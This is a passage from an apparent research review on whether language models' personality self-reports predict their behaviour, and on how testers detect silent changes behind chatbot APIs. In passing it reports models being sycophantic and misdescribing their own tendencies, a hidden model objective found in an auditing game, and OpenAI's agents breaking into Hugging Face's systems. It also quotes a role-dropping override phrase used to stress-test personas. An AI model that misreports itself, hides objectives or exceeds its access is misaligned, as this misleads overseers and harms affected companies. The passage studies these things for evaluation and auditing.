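| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
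| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, the first three tasks had a combined correlation of 0.40, not far below the human figure for intentions. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five trait for each of these tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. This difference is strong evidence that the choice of questions matters.

In a test of implicit bias, the model matched names from different social groups with positive or negative words. It gave more stereotyped answers when it had stated a stronger intention to be unbiased. The researchers had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The link is stable, but a customer who took the model's stated intention at face value would wrongly expect less stereotyped answers.

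The human figure of 0.47 also isn't directly comparable with these correlations, because it describes differences between people, whereas each correlation here describes one model across about 54 runs with different settings. A correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy means that a typical model tended to give in more often in the runs where its answers to the questions were more sycophantic. It doesn't show that the questions could identify which of two chatbots is less sycophantic.

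### How a shared conversation creates consistency

When a questionnaire and a task are in the same conversation, the model's answers can influence its behaviour on the task, just as they influence its answers to later items. Suppose a model has no settled tendency to resist pressure, and says in half of all conversations that it will hold its ground. If it then acts as it said 75% of the time, only because its statement is in the text, its answers and behaviour will correlate at 0.50. If the task is in a new conversation, the model will hold its ground half the time regardless of what it said earlier, and the correlation will be zero.

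The sycophancy results fit this explanation well. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Qwen3 235B's behaviour almost reversed (correlation −0.96). The questions seem to have changed how the models behaved. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports that models asked to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to adopt it.

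Yang and colleagues used the same effect to narrow the gap between self-report and behaviour in 12 of 13 models. Before each decision, they had the model write down its personality traits, identify which ones were relevant to the situation, and plan how to act consistently with them. This may help developers keep a character in role, but it doesn't show that the original self-report was accurate, because the procedure changes the behaviour to fit the description.

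Priming can't explain all the results in the June study. The correlation for honesty mostly remained when the researchers separated the conversations, which suggests that something in the model affects both its answers and its behaviour. Two of the 11 models also kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65 in Claude Haiku 4.5 but rose from 0.38 to 0.66 in Llama 3.3 70B, where it should have fallen if priming were the cause.

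### Questions written for chatbots

If human traits are the problem, questions about chatbot habits should predict a model's behavior better. Contreras tested this in June 2026 by having 25 models from 17 developers answer the 300-item questionnaire described earlier. Contreras then sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies for the five qualities in the questionnaire.

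| Quality | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | 95% confidence interval | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.31 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The upper end of that interval is just below the 0.20 found for broad traits in people. This is a poor result because two features of the design should have raised the correlation: the items described specific habits, and the raters' scores combined many replies per model.

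Guardedness was the clearest failure, because people rated it more reliably than any other quality. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 71% of the highest value possible given the reliability of the measurements. With only 25 models, however, that correlation isn't significantly different from zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in the replies (a correlation of 0.12).

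Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against automated judges would have thought it worked quite well. The difference is only just statistically significant, so other researchers should try to reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

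The question format may explain some of the failure. The 300 items included 60 short scenarios about the same habits as the rating items, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's answers to rating items may reflect how it fills in surveys more than how it answers users.

*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) suggests that models' predictions of their own behaviour rely mostly on general knowledge about AI systems. These predictions correlated with what the models did at 0.24. Asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35). Frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

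A self-report can predict behaviour without helping anyone choose between models. Suppose every chatbot says it adds disclaimers to medical advice, and nearly all of them do. The answer is usually accurate, but it doesn't help a company find the chatbot that adds the fewest.

### Personas that fade

Developers who give a chatbot a character need to know whether it acts in character, and for how long. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They chose ADHD because it has a questionnaire with matching self-report and observer forms, each scored from 0 to 36. Each model then talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Every six turns, the model filled in the self-report form, and three language models that had not seen its character description rated what it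 had said.

Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of characters with severe ADHD rose by an average of 0.20 points, while their observer ratings fell by 3.50. Observer ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who checked the character only with a questionnaire would have missed the change.

This is probably because the character description is still in the text, so the model can answer the questionnaire directly from it, while its replies increasingly follow the recent conversation, though the study's design can't confirm this. A calm conversation also gives a character few chances to show restlessness, and the three judges agreed less with each other as the conversation went on. Their ratings otherwise seem trustworthy, since they closely matched those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts.

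Self-reports were also a poor guide to models without an assigned character. In a related experiment, models wrote about a working day and then filled in the form. With no character description, they gave themselves an average of 14.7 points, and the observers gave them 2.2.

Assigned characters do affect some kinds of behaviour. In that experiment, the character accounted for 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings, and Serapio-García and colleagues found that personality prompts changed the style of status updates. But in *The Personality Illusion*, telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness and had a weak, inconsistent effect on sycophancy. Telling them to be self-controlled didn't reliably change how many cards they turned over. Most of these results make sense if a persona prompt changes how a model writes more than what it decides.

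Song and colleagues found a similar split when they told models to answer as members of a group, such as older people or left-wing voters. The models' answers to the longer values questionnaire changed in ways that resembled the real differences between those groups in a European survey, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity was −0.03 for changes in which replies to users the models preferred.

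### What reconciles the results

Sorting the studies by what the model was asked, and when, resolves much of their disagreement. The highest positive correlations between answers and behavior came from questions about the exact task, asked in the same conversation. Scores on broad traits predicted little even within the same conversation. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the model's answers no longer predicted sycophancy, which depends heavily on what the model has just read, but they still predicted honesty about confidence.

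The studies also compared different things. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared each model with itself across many settings, while Contreras, Taubenfeld and colleagues, and Jung and colleagues compared models with each other. A model's answers might track changes in its own behaviour without predicting how it differs from other models, so the June results don't refute each other.

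The poor results for questions about chatbot habits are harder to explain. These questions were more specific than Big Five items, but "I tend to add disclaimers" still covers every kind of conversation, whereas the intention questions named a particular game or task. It is unknown whether that difference is enough to explain the results. A useful test would ask dozens of models what they intend to do in one well-defined task, observe each of them many times in new conversations, and check whether their stated intentions rank them in the same order as their behavior.

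It is also unclear why models differ so much. In a shared conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same company. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) looked for a cause inside models, which requires access to their weights. It found that the patterns of internal activity that shift a model's self-reports are almost unrelated to those that shift its behaviour. Training could therefore easily change self-reports without changing behaviour, or the reverse, and how closely the two match might depend on the details of each model's training.

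## What can answers alone not settle?

Even if a chatbot's answers match its behaviour in every test, the tester still won't know what produces the answers. Companies can build systems in very different ways and get the same replies from them. The differences may show only when something about the system changes.

### Three chatbots with the same score

Suppose three companies' chatbots each average 4.4 out of 5 for agreeableness on a balanced questionnaire. The first company trained its model to be agreeable. The second added a hidden system prompt to an ordinary model, with instructions to be warm and accommodating. The third put a blunt model behind a filter, a separate program that replaces unfriendly replies, including unfriendly self-ratings.

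In symbols, the reply y to a message x is

$$y = F(M_\theta(s, x))$$

where M_θ is the model with weights θ, s is the system prompt and F is the filter. A tester with query access chooses x and sees y. Many combinations of θ, s and F give the same replies to any finite set of messages. Adding items to the questionnaire rules out some combinations but never leaves only one.

| Change | Trained chatbot | Prompted chatbot | Filtered chatbot |
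|---|---|---|---|
| The company rewrites the system prompt | Mostly stays agreeable | Becomes ordinary | Still looks agreeable |
| The company removes any filter | Stays agreeable | Stays agreeable | Becomes blunt |
| A user tells it to drop any role | Mostly stays agreeable | Often becomes ordinary | Still looks agreeable |

A tester can tell a model to drop any role, but only the company can change its own prompt or filter. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried such instructions on three small open-weight models in *Open Character Training*. They gave each model 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or sycophantic, through training, a system prompt or steering (adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity). They sent 500 requests with added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" and used a classifier to predict which character each reply expressed.

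The characters made with system prompts broke down easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The characters made with steering held up well in two models and poorly in the third. Those made with training held up best on average.

The instruction therefore gives a tester some evidence about the cause, but not proof. A hidden prompt may tell the model to ignore such requests, and a filter would keep replacing unfriendly replies whatever the user wrote. The models in the experiment also had fewer than 10 billion weights, and larger ones may stay in a prompted character better.

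Which of the three it is matters a great deal to a developer who plans to use the same model through an API, with a new system prompt and no filter, but it may not matter to a customer who will only use the finished chatbot.

### Hidden prompts, routers and filters

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which a change to the hidden system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok reached users on X. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The incident in that headline happened in May, when someone changed the prompt without permission. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according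 to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

Users could see that Grok's replies had changed, but they couldn't tell from the posts whether xAI had changed the prompt or the weights. The explanation came from xAI. After the May incident, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders look for changes as long as the published prompt is the one in use. The modified prompts belonged to the version of Grok on X, so a tester who sent a questionnaire through xAI's API could have missed them.

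Some services also switch between models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a program that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The computer scientist Jiaxuan You told Fortune (2025) that he believed parts of a single request sometimes went to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later rolled this router back.

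In September 2025 the company was testing a different kind of routing. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT might switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic, and would name the active model if asked. During a personality test, such a system could send "Often feel blue" to one model and "Like order" to another. The neuroticism score would then describe one model and the conscientiousness score the other.

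When the weights are public, researchers can separate a model from whatever surrounds it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that refuses many political questions or answers them with the Chinese Communist Party's position. Anyone can run R1 on their own machines, where its refusals can't come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the gap, but the result still suggests that much of the censorship is specific to R1.

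*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have since edited R1's weights to remove the censorship while largely preserving its benchmark results. It calls the boundary between the weights and external filters "empirically opaque" for models with closed weights.

### What each claim requires

The hidden parts of a service matter more for some claims than for others.

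| Claim | Evidence needed | How far queries go |
|---|---|---|
| This endpoint answered this way on these dates | The exact prompts, replies, settings and dates | All the way |
| It would answer this way under other wordings | Answers to many wordings, with balanced keying | To wordings like the ones tested |
| It differs from other models | The same test on those models, and evidence that the items measure the same thing in each | Most of the way, with enough models |
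| It will act accordingly | Its behaviour in separate conversations, on the tasks that matter | To tasks like the ones tested, while the system stays the same |
| An internal state causes its answers | A change to that state, followed by the predicted change in the answers | They can rule out some explanations but can't confirm one |

The claims get harder to support further down the table, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A chatbot can act as its answers suggest without differing from other chatbots, and an internal state could cause its answers without affecting what else it does.

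Claims about other wordings and future behaviour go beyond the replies that the tester has seen. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Suppose a tester assumes that the test messages are a random sample of what users will send. If none of n messages gets a hostile reply, the highest rate of hostile replies that is still plausible at the 95% level is

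$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 messages, this limit is 1%, so a service that handles a million messages a day could still send up to 10,000 hostile replies. The limit no longer applies if users start sending a different kind of message or the company edits the system prompt.

### Does a trait cause the answers?

The last row of the table follows from the causal view of validity, in which a test is valid only if the trait itself produces the differences in scores. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden contrast this view with the prevailing theory, which they think focuses on meaning and correlation.

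A correlation between test scores and behavior would not distinguish the three agreeable chatbots, because each could score 4.4 and also treat users kindly in every task. A sentence in the system prompt causes both the score and the kindness in the prompted chatbot, while a separate program causes both in the filtered one. If the company deleted the sentence or switched off the program, the score would drop even though the model's weights had not changed. Only in the trained chatbot could the cause be a lasting property of the model. Even there, training might have taught the model two separate habits, one for questionnaires and one for users.

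A customer can sensibly treat an agreeableness score as describing the whole service, including its prompt and filter, but then the score can't be carried over to another product that uses the same model.

Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases where the process behind an answer differs from the one the interpretation assumes. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary movements.

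Testers can sometimes show with queries alone that a model is using a shortcut instead of the ability being tested. Lin describes a test of recognising social blunders on which Llama 2 70B did better than both people and GPT-4. The model tended to assume that characters didn't know the relevant facts, which happened to be right in the original stories. When researchers added stories that implied the character did know, the model failed to adjust, which ruled out the explanation that it was tracking what characters knew. If it had passed the new stories too, some other shortcut might still have explained its success.

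### Looking for traits inside a model

Researchers with a model's weights can look for the cause more directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, written h. A linear probe is a formula that estimates a trait score from them:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers learn w and b from examples with known scores. They call the list w a direction. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations (h becomes h + αw) to see whether the model's output changes.

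In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They recorded the model's activations as it played each character and learned a direction for each Big Five trait. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of a trait. Adding the extraversion direction changed which of ten self-descriptions the model picked, but steering had little effect on the model's open-ended writing.

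These probes aren't an independent check on the questionnaire, because they were trained on answers the model gave in character. Even an accurate probe shows only a correlation, as *Don't Ask* (2026) notes of probes in general. In Anthropic's work on persona vectors, as Frising and Balcells describe it, a language model judged how strongly replies expressed a trait, so the vectors didn't depend on self-ratings. But that work covered only a few undesirable behaviours, such as sycophancy and making things up.

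*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares a model's internal directions with both its questionnaire answers and its behaviour. When only the answers and behaviour can be observed, a gap between them has at least three possible explanations. Different internal patterns may produce each, one shared pattern may affect ratings and actions differently, or the questionnaire and the task may not have put the model in comparable states.

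To narrow this down, the researchers added the same direction, at the same strength, while a model answered questionnaires and while it played two games that involve risk, a card game and a balloon-pumping game. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They counted an effect only if it was well beyond what random directions produced.

| How researchers built the direction | Questionnaire answers | Behaviour in the games |
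|---|---|---|
| From descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | Shifted in 31 of 40 cases | Shifted in 0 of 40 cases |
| From the model's own choices in the games | Weak, inconsistent effects | Shifted in all 16 cases |

The researchers could combine directions so that a model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. When they tried to make a model's self-description and behavior diverge, they succeeded 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

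These results favour separate internal patterns, at least for risk-taking in small models. They are weaker evidence about what normally produces the answers, because adding a pattern artificially shows only that it can change an answer.

Internal measurements, like questionnaire scores, depend on the method. Frising and Balcells obtained nearly separate directions for the five traits when they fitted them to trait scores. When they instead looked for the directions in which activations varied most, the results for different traits tended to point the same way. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites another study in which the Big Five directions overlapped. Internal measurements have therefore not settled whether the five traits are separate inside models.

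### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough for a rigorous audit. Query access doesn't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its replies to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect replies and look for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor could check whether they encode the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be tailoring its replies to those politics. This would be strong evidence, but it is hard to obtain because a poor probe can miss information that is there.

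Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having its weights to being able to inspect every component as well. Querying has the advantage of testing the finished model. Training data and design details can't replace it, because developers can build models that behave very differently from the same data or the same design. But Cen and Alur's claim that the results of query audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because models answer personality items differently when they can recognise the questionnaire, and a company could treat an auditor's queries differently from its customers' queries.

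The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Cen and Alur defend query access only as a minimum. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure how much further access adds. They trained detectors for three audit tasks and varied the number of queries, the size of the detector and the access to internals. For two of the tasks, they report the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

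- Estimating how differently a model treats two groups on average. With reasonably large detectors, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- Detecting a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. With only the model's final predictions, detectors stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they had. Each added level of access helped, except for one middle layer.
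- Detecting lies by four language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, detectors reached 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer they reached 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer 0.98.

Access to a model's internals did not fully solve lie detection. Detectors with full access and all the data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds.

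An average trait score resembles the comparison of two groups because both use averages over a model's outputs. A tester who wants a more precise score should therefore probably ask for more queries first. Checking whether a chatbot describes itself honestly, or whether its answers come from the advertised model, is closer to the other two tasks. The parallel is loose, since Goyal and colleagues did not test personality scores, and the models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers.

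They also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. This supports Casper and colleagues' position, although the first team's advantage may have come partly from the training data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders rarely get this much access. Even a serious incident may not change that. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

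### What the weights would add

A tester with a copy of the weights has a model that nobody else can update. The tester can write the system prompt or leave it out, run the model without a filter, and change its activations. The tester can also compare the scores of copies trained to behave differently, which comes closest to the causal test that Borsboom and colleagues require.

The weights alone would not fully explain the prompted or the filtered chatbot. A tester who had them would find an ordinary model behind the prompted chatbot and a blunt one behind the filtered chatbot, and could infer that something outside the model made each service agreeable. The prompt, filter and router are elsewhere in the company's systems, so seeing them requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes documentation and details of how the company runs the model. Charnock and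 colleagues propose three access levels, the highest of which combines full access to the model with comprehensive information of this kind.

A tester also can't learn from the weights what "agreeable" or "anxious" should mean for a chatbot. Frising and Balcells named their directions after human traits because they fitted them to scores on a human questionnaire. Lin suggests developing computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in explaining behaviour without assuming a human mechanism. An analog of anxiety might consist of more hesitation, negative wording and expressions of uncertainty, with no bodily response to a threat. Researchers would have to argue that this pattern should be called anxiety, then show that it predicts something anxiety ought to predict, such as excessive caution in a low-stakes task.

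## How can a tester tell that the model behind a service has changed?

A trait score obtained through an endpoint describes the system that answered on the day of the test. The provider can replace parts of that system without changing the endpoint's name or telling anyone, so a tester with only query access has to infer such changes from the replies.

### What can change under one name

The biggest possible change is a new set of weights, either because the model was trained further or because the provider switched to a different one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 Together AI redirected an endpoint named after the model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model twice the size. Together AI announced this in its public changelog, but providers don't announce every change.

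A provider can also quantize the model, which means storing the same weights at lower precision, for example with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters its probabilities. A new system prompt can change the replies too, as it did with Grok.

The software and hardware that run a model can also affect its replies. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report detecting a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

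Choosing a snapshot, a dated release that the provider says will not change, lowers the risk that the weights will change. But users can't check that promise directly, and the provider may still change the software and hardware that run the model.

### Why identical requests can get different replies

An unchanged model can give different replies to the same query even at temperature zero, so a different reply does not prove that the model has changed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to several services and to their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with random sampling off. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

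Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities behind a tester's reply. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the service is. Batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, which changes how the results are rounded. Rounding alone can't explain the variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time. Willison quotes the lab's conclusion that the varying load is the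 main reason nearly all endpoints are non-deterministic.

Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

### Do two sets of replies come from the same distribution?

One changed reply proves little, so a tester needs to compare sets of replies. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original system gives reply y to message x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the current one does. The tester wants to know whether P and Q are the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) named this problem in *Model Equality Testing*. To look for change over time, the tester collects the original system's replies from the endpoint at an earlier date. To check whether a service runs the open-weight model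 it advertises, the tester collects them from a trusted copy of that model.

Long replies almost never repeat word for word, so Gao and colleagues compare them position by position. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two replies match. The test statistic is

$$D = \overline{k}_{PP} + \overline{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\overline{k}_{PQ}$$

The first two terms are the average match between replies within each set, and the last is the average match between replies from different sets. If nothing has changed, replies match across the sets about as often as within them, so D is close to zero.

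With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% in simulations, so it detected a typical alteration about three times out of four. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They also found that training Llama 3 8B on computer code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. A tester can therefore sometimes detect an update without knowing its purpose.

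*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to a local copy of the model. The test scores each reply by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among them, so the positions spread evenly over many prompts. Positions that bunch together indicate that the models differ.

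The rank-based test usually detected alterations better than the matching test did, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Formatting also misled the rank-based test less easily. When one service left out the space at the start of each reply, the matching test reported a difference every time. But the rank-based test needs the model's weights, so it can't be used to monitor Claude or GPT.

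### Tracking log probabilities

A token's log probability carries more information than the token itself, because it can shift slightly even when the chosen token stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues based their log probability test on this.

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
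2. Collect N replies, and another N later.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each set, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Pool all 2N replies, split them at random into two new sets and recompute S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these reshuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

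Here n is the number of tokens, and the two ā terms are token i's averages before and after. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before, and −0.7, −1.0 and −3.6 after. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so S is 0.33. If only 3 of 1,000 reshuffles give an S of at least 0.33, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared their test with model equality testing and with a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives each test's AUC, the probability that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

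| Test | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reply to each prompt every hour, so collecting two sets of ten takes 20 hours. The log probability test's advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the intervals overlap, but the test costs far less. It was also far more sensitive to some small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be deleted and model equality testing needed about half.

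The test is so cheap that the researchers ran it hourly on 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. They had no way of knowing when real changes occurred, so they set a strict threshold. They counted a change only if S, computed between consecutive 24-hour periods, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI, which served their own closed models, had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of monitoring, while those run by the other eight providers had 36 in 33.1 years. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't guarantee that a company hosting the model will keep its service constant.

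None of the suspected changes were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year (3 / 6.9), and smaller changes could have stayed under the threshold. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

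The test's biggest limitation is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. A provider can also obstruct the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This makes one-token monitoring of those models impossible on OpenRouter. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and keep the reply constant. The test can't identify the cause of a change it detects.

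### Tests that need only text

In 2026, researchers found cheaper ways to test endpoints that return only text. Chauvin and colleagues' newer method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature zero. These near-ties make questionnaire scores fragile at temperature zero, but they are well suited to detecting change because even a tiny alteration to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing.

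To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester records 50 replies to each of five border inputs, then later collects three new replies to each. If two answers to an input are still equally likely, all three new replies will match a quarter of the time, so one input isn't enough to show that the model has changed. The probability of this happening by chance for all five inputs is about 0.001 (0.25⁵).

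At a cost of $2.20 a year, B3IT detected model changes with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for model equality testing. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes, including the Mistral replacement listed in Together AI's changelog. But the tester must be able to see the first token the model generates and control the temperature, so the method can't be used on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

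Every few hours, Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests, converts the replies to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far the new set is from the original one. It does not need border inputs. In trials it detected a new model, new serving software and a switch to 8-bit weights at the first check after the change, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

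Frequent checks can produce many false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 a year. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence across checks with a statistic that stays valid however often they look at it. They also found large differences between providers. In November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 indicated a change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable.

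The cheapest text-only audit of current models comes from Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, and the favourites differ. For each of five such questions, the researchers store 1,000 answers from a trusted endpoint and compare them with 50 answers from the endpoint they are checking. They use a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts O with the counts E expected if both endpoints had the same preferences:

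$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

Suppose the trusted endpoint answered "7" 700 times out of 1,000, and the other endpoint did so 20 times out of 50. The chi-squared statistic is 19.9. If both endpoints had the same underlying rate of answering "7", a statistic at least this large would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on every pair of 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and it clearly separated them, even when both came from the same family. For the four models whose costs they report, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But they swapped whole models, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a little extra training.

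The test can also raise an alarm when only the model's settings or system prompt have changed. For GPT-6 Sol, all the larger changes of this kind triggered an alarm every time. This is a drawback for a customer who only wants to know whether the right model is answering, but it is useful for someone tracking a trait score, because a new system prompt can change the score too.

### What an alarm means for a trait score

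Detecting a change in the model does not show that a trait has changed. B3IT detected models trained on a single extra example with an AUC of 0.87, but so little training would probably not make a chatbot noticeably less agreeable. In one suspected change from the log probability study, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text.

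The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the service is unchanged either. If a company starts sending emotional messages to a different model, the reply to "x" may stay the same while the neuroticism score changes. Questionnaire items also have a short list of possible answers, so a tester could add some to the regular checks and count the answers as Miao and colleagues do. An alarm from those items would at least involve answers that count toward the score.

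### Substituted models and proof from hardware

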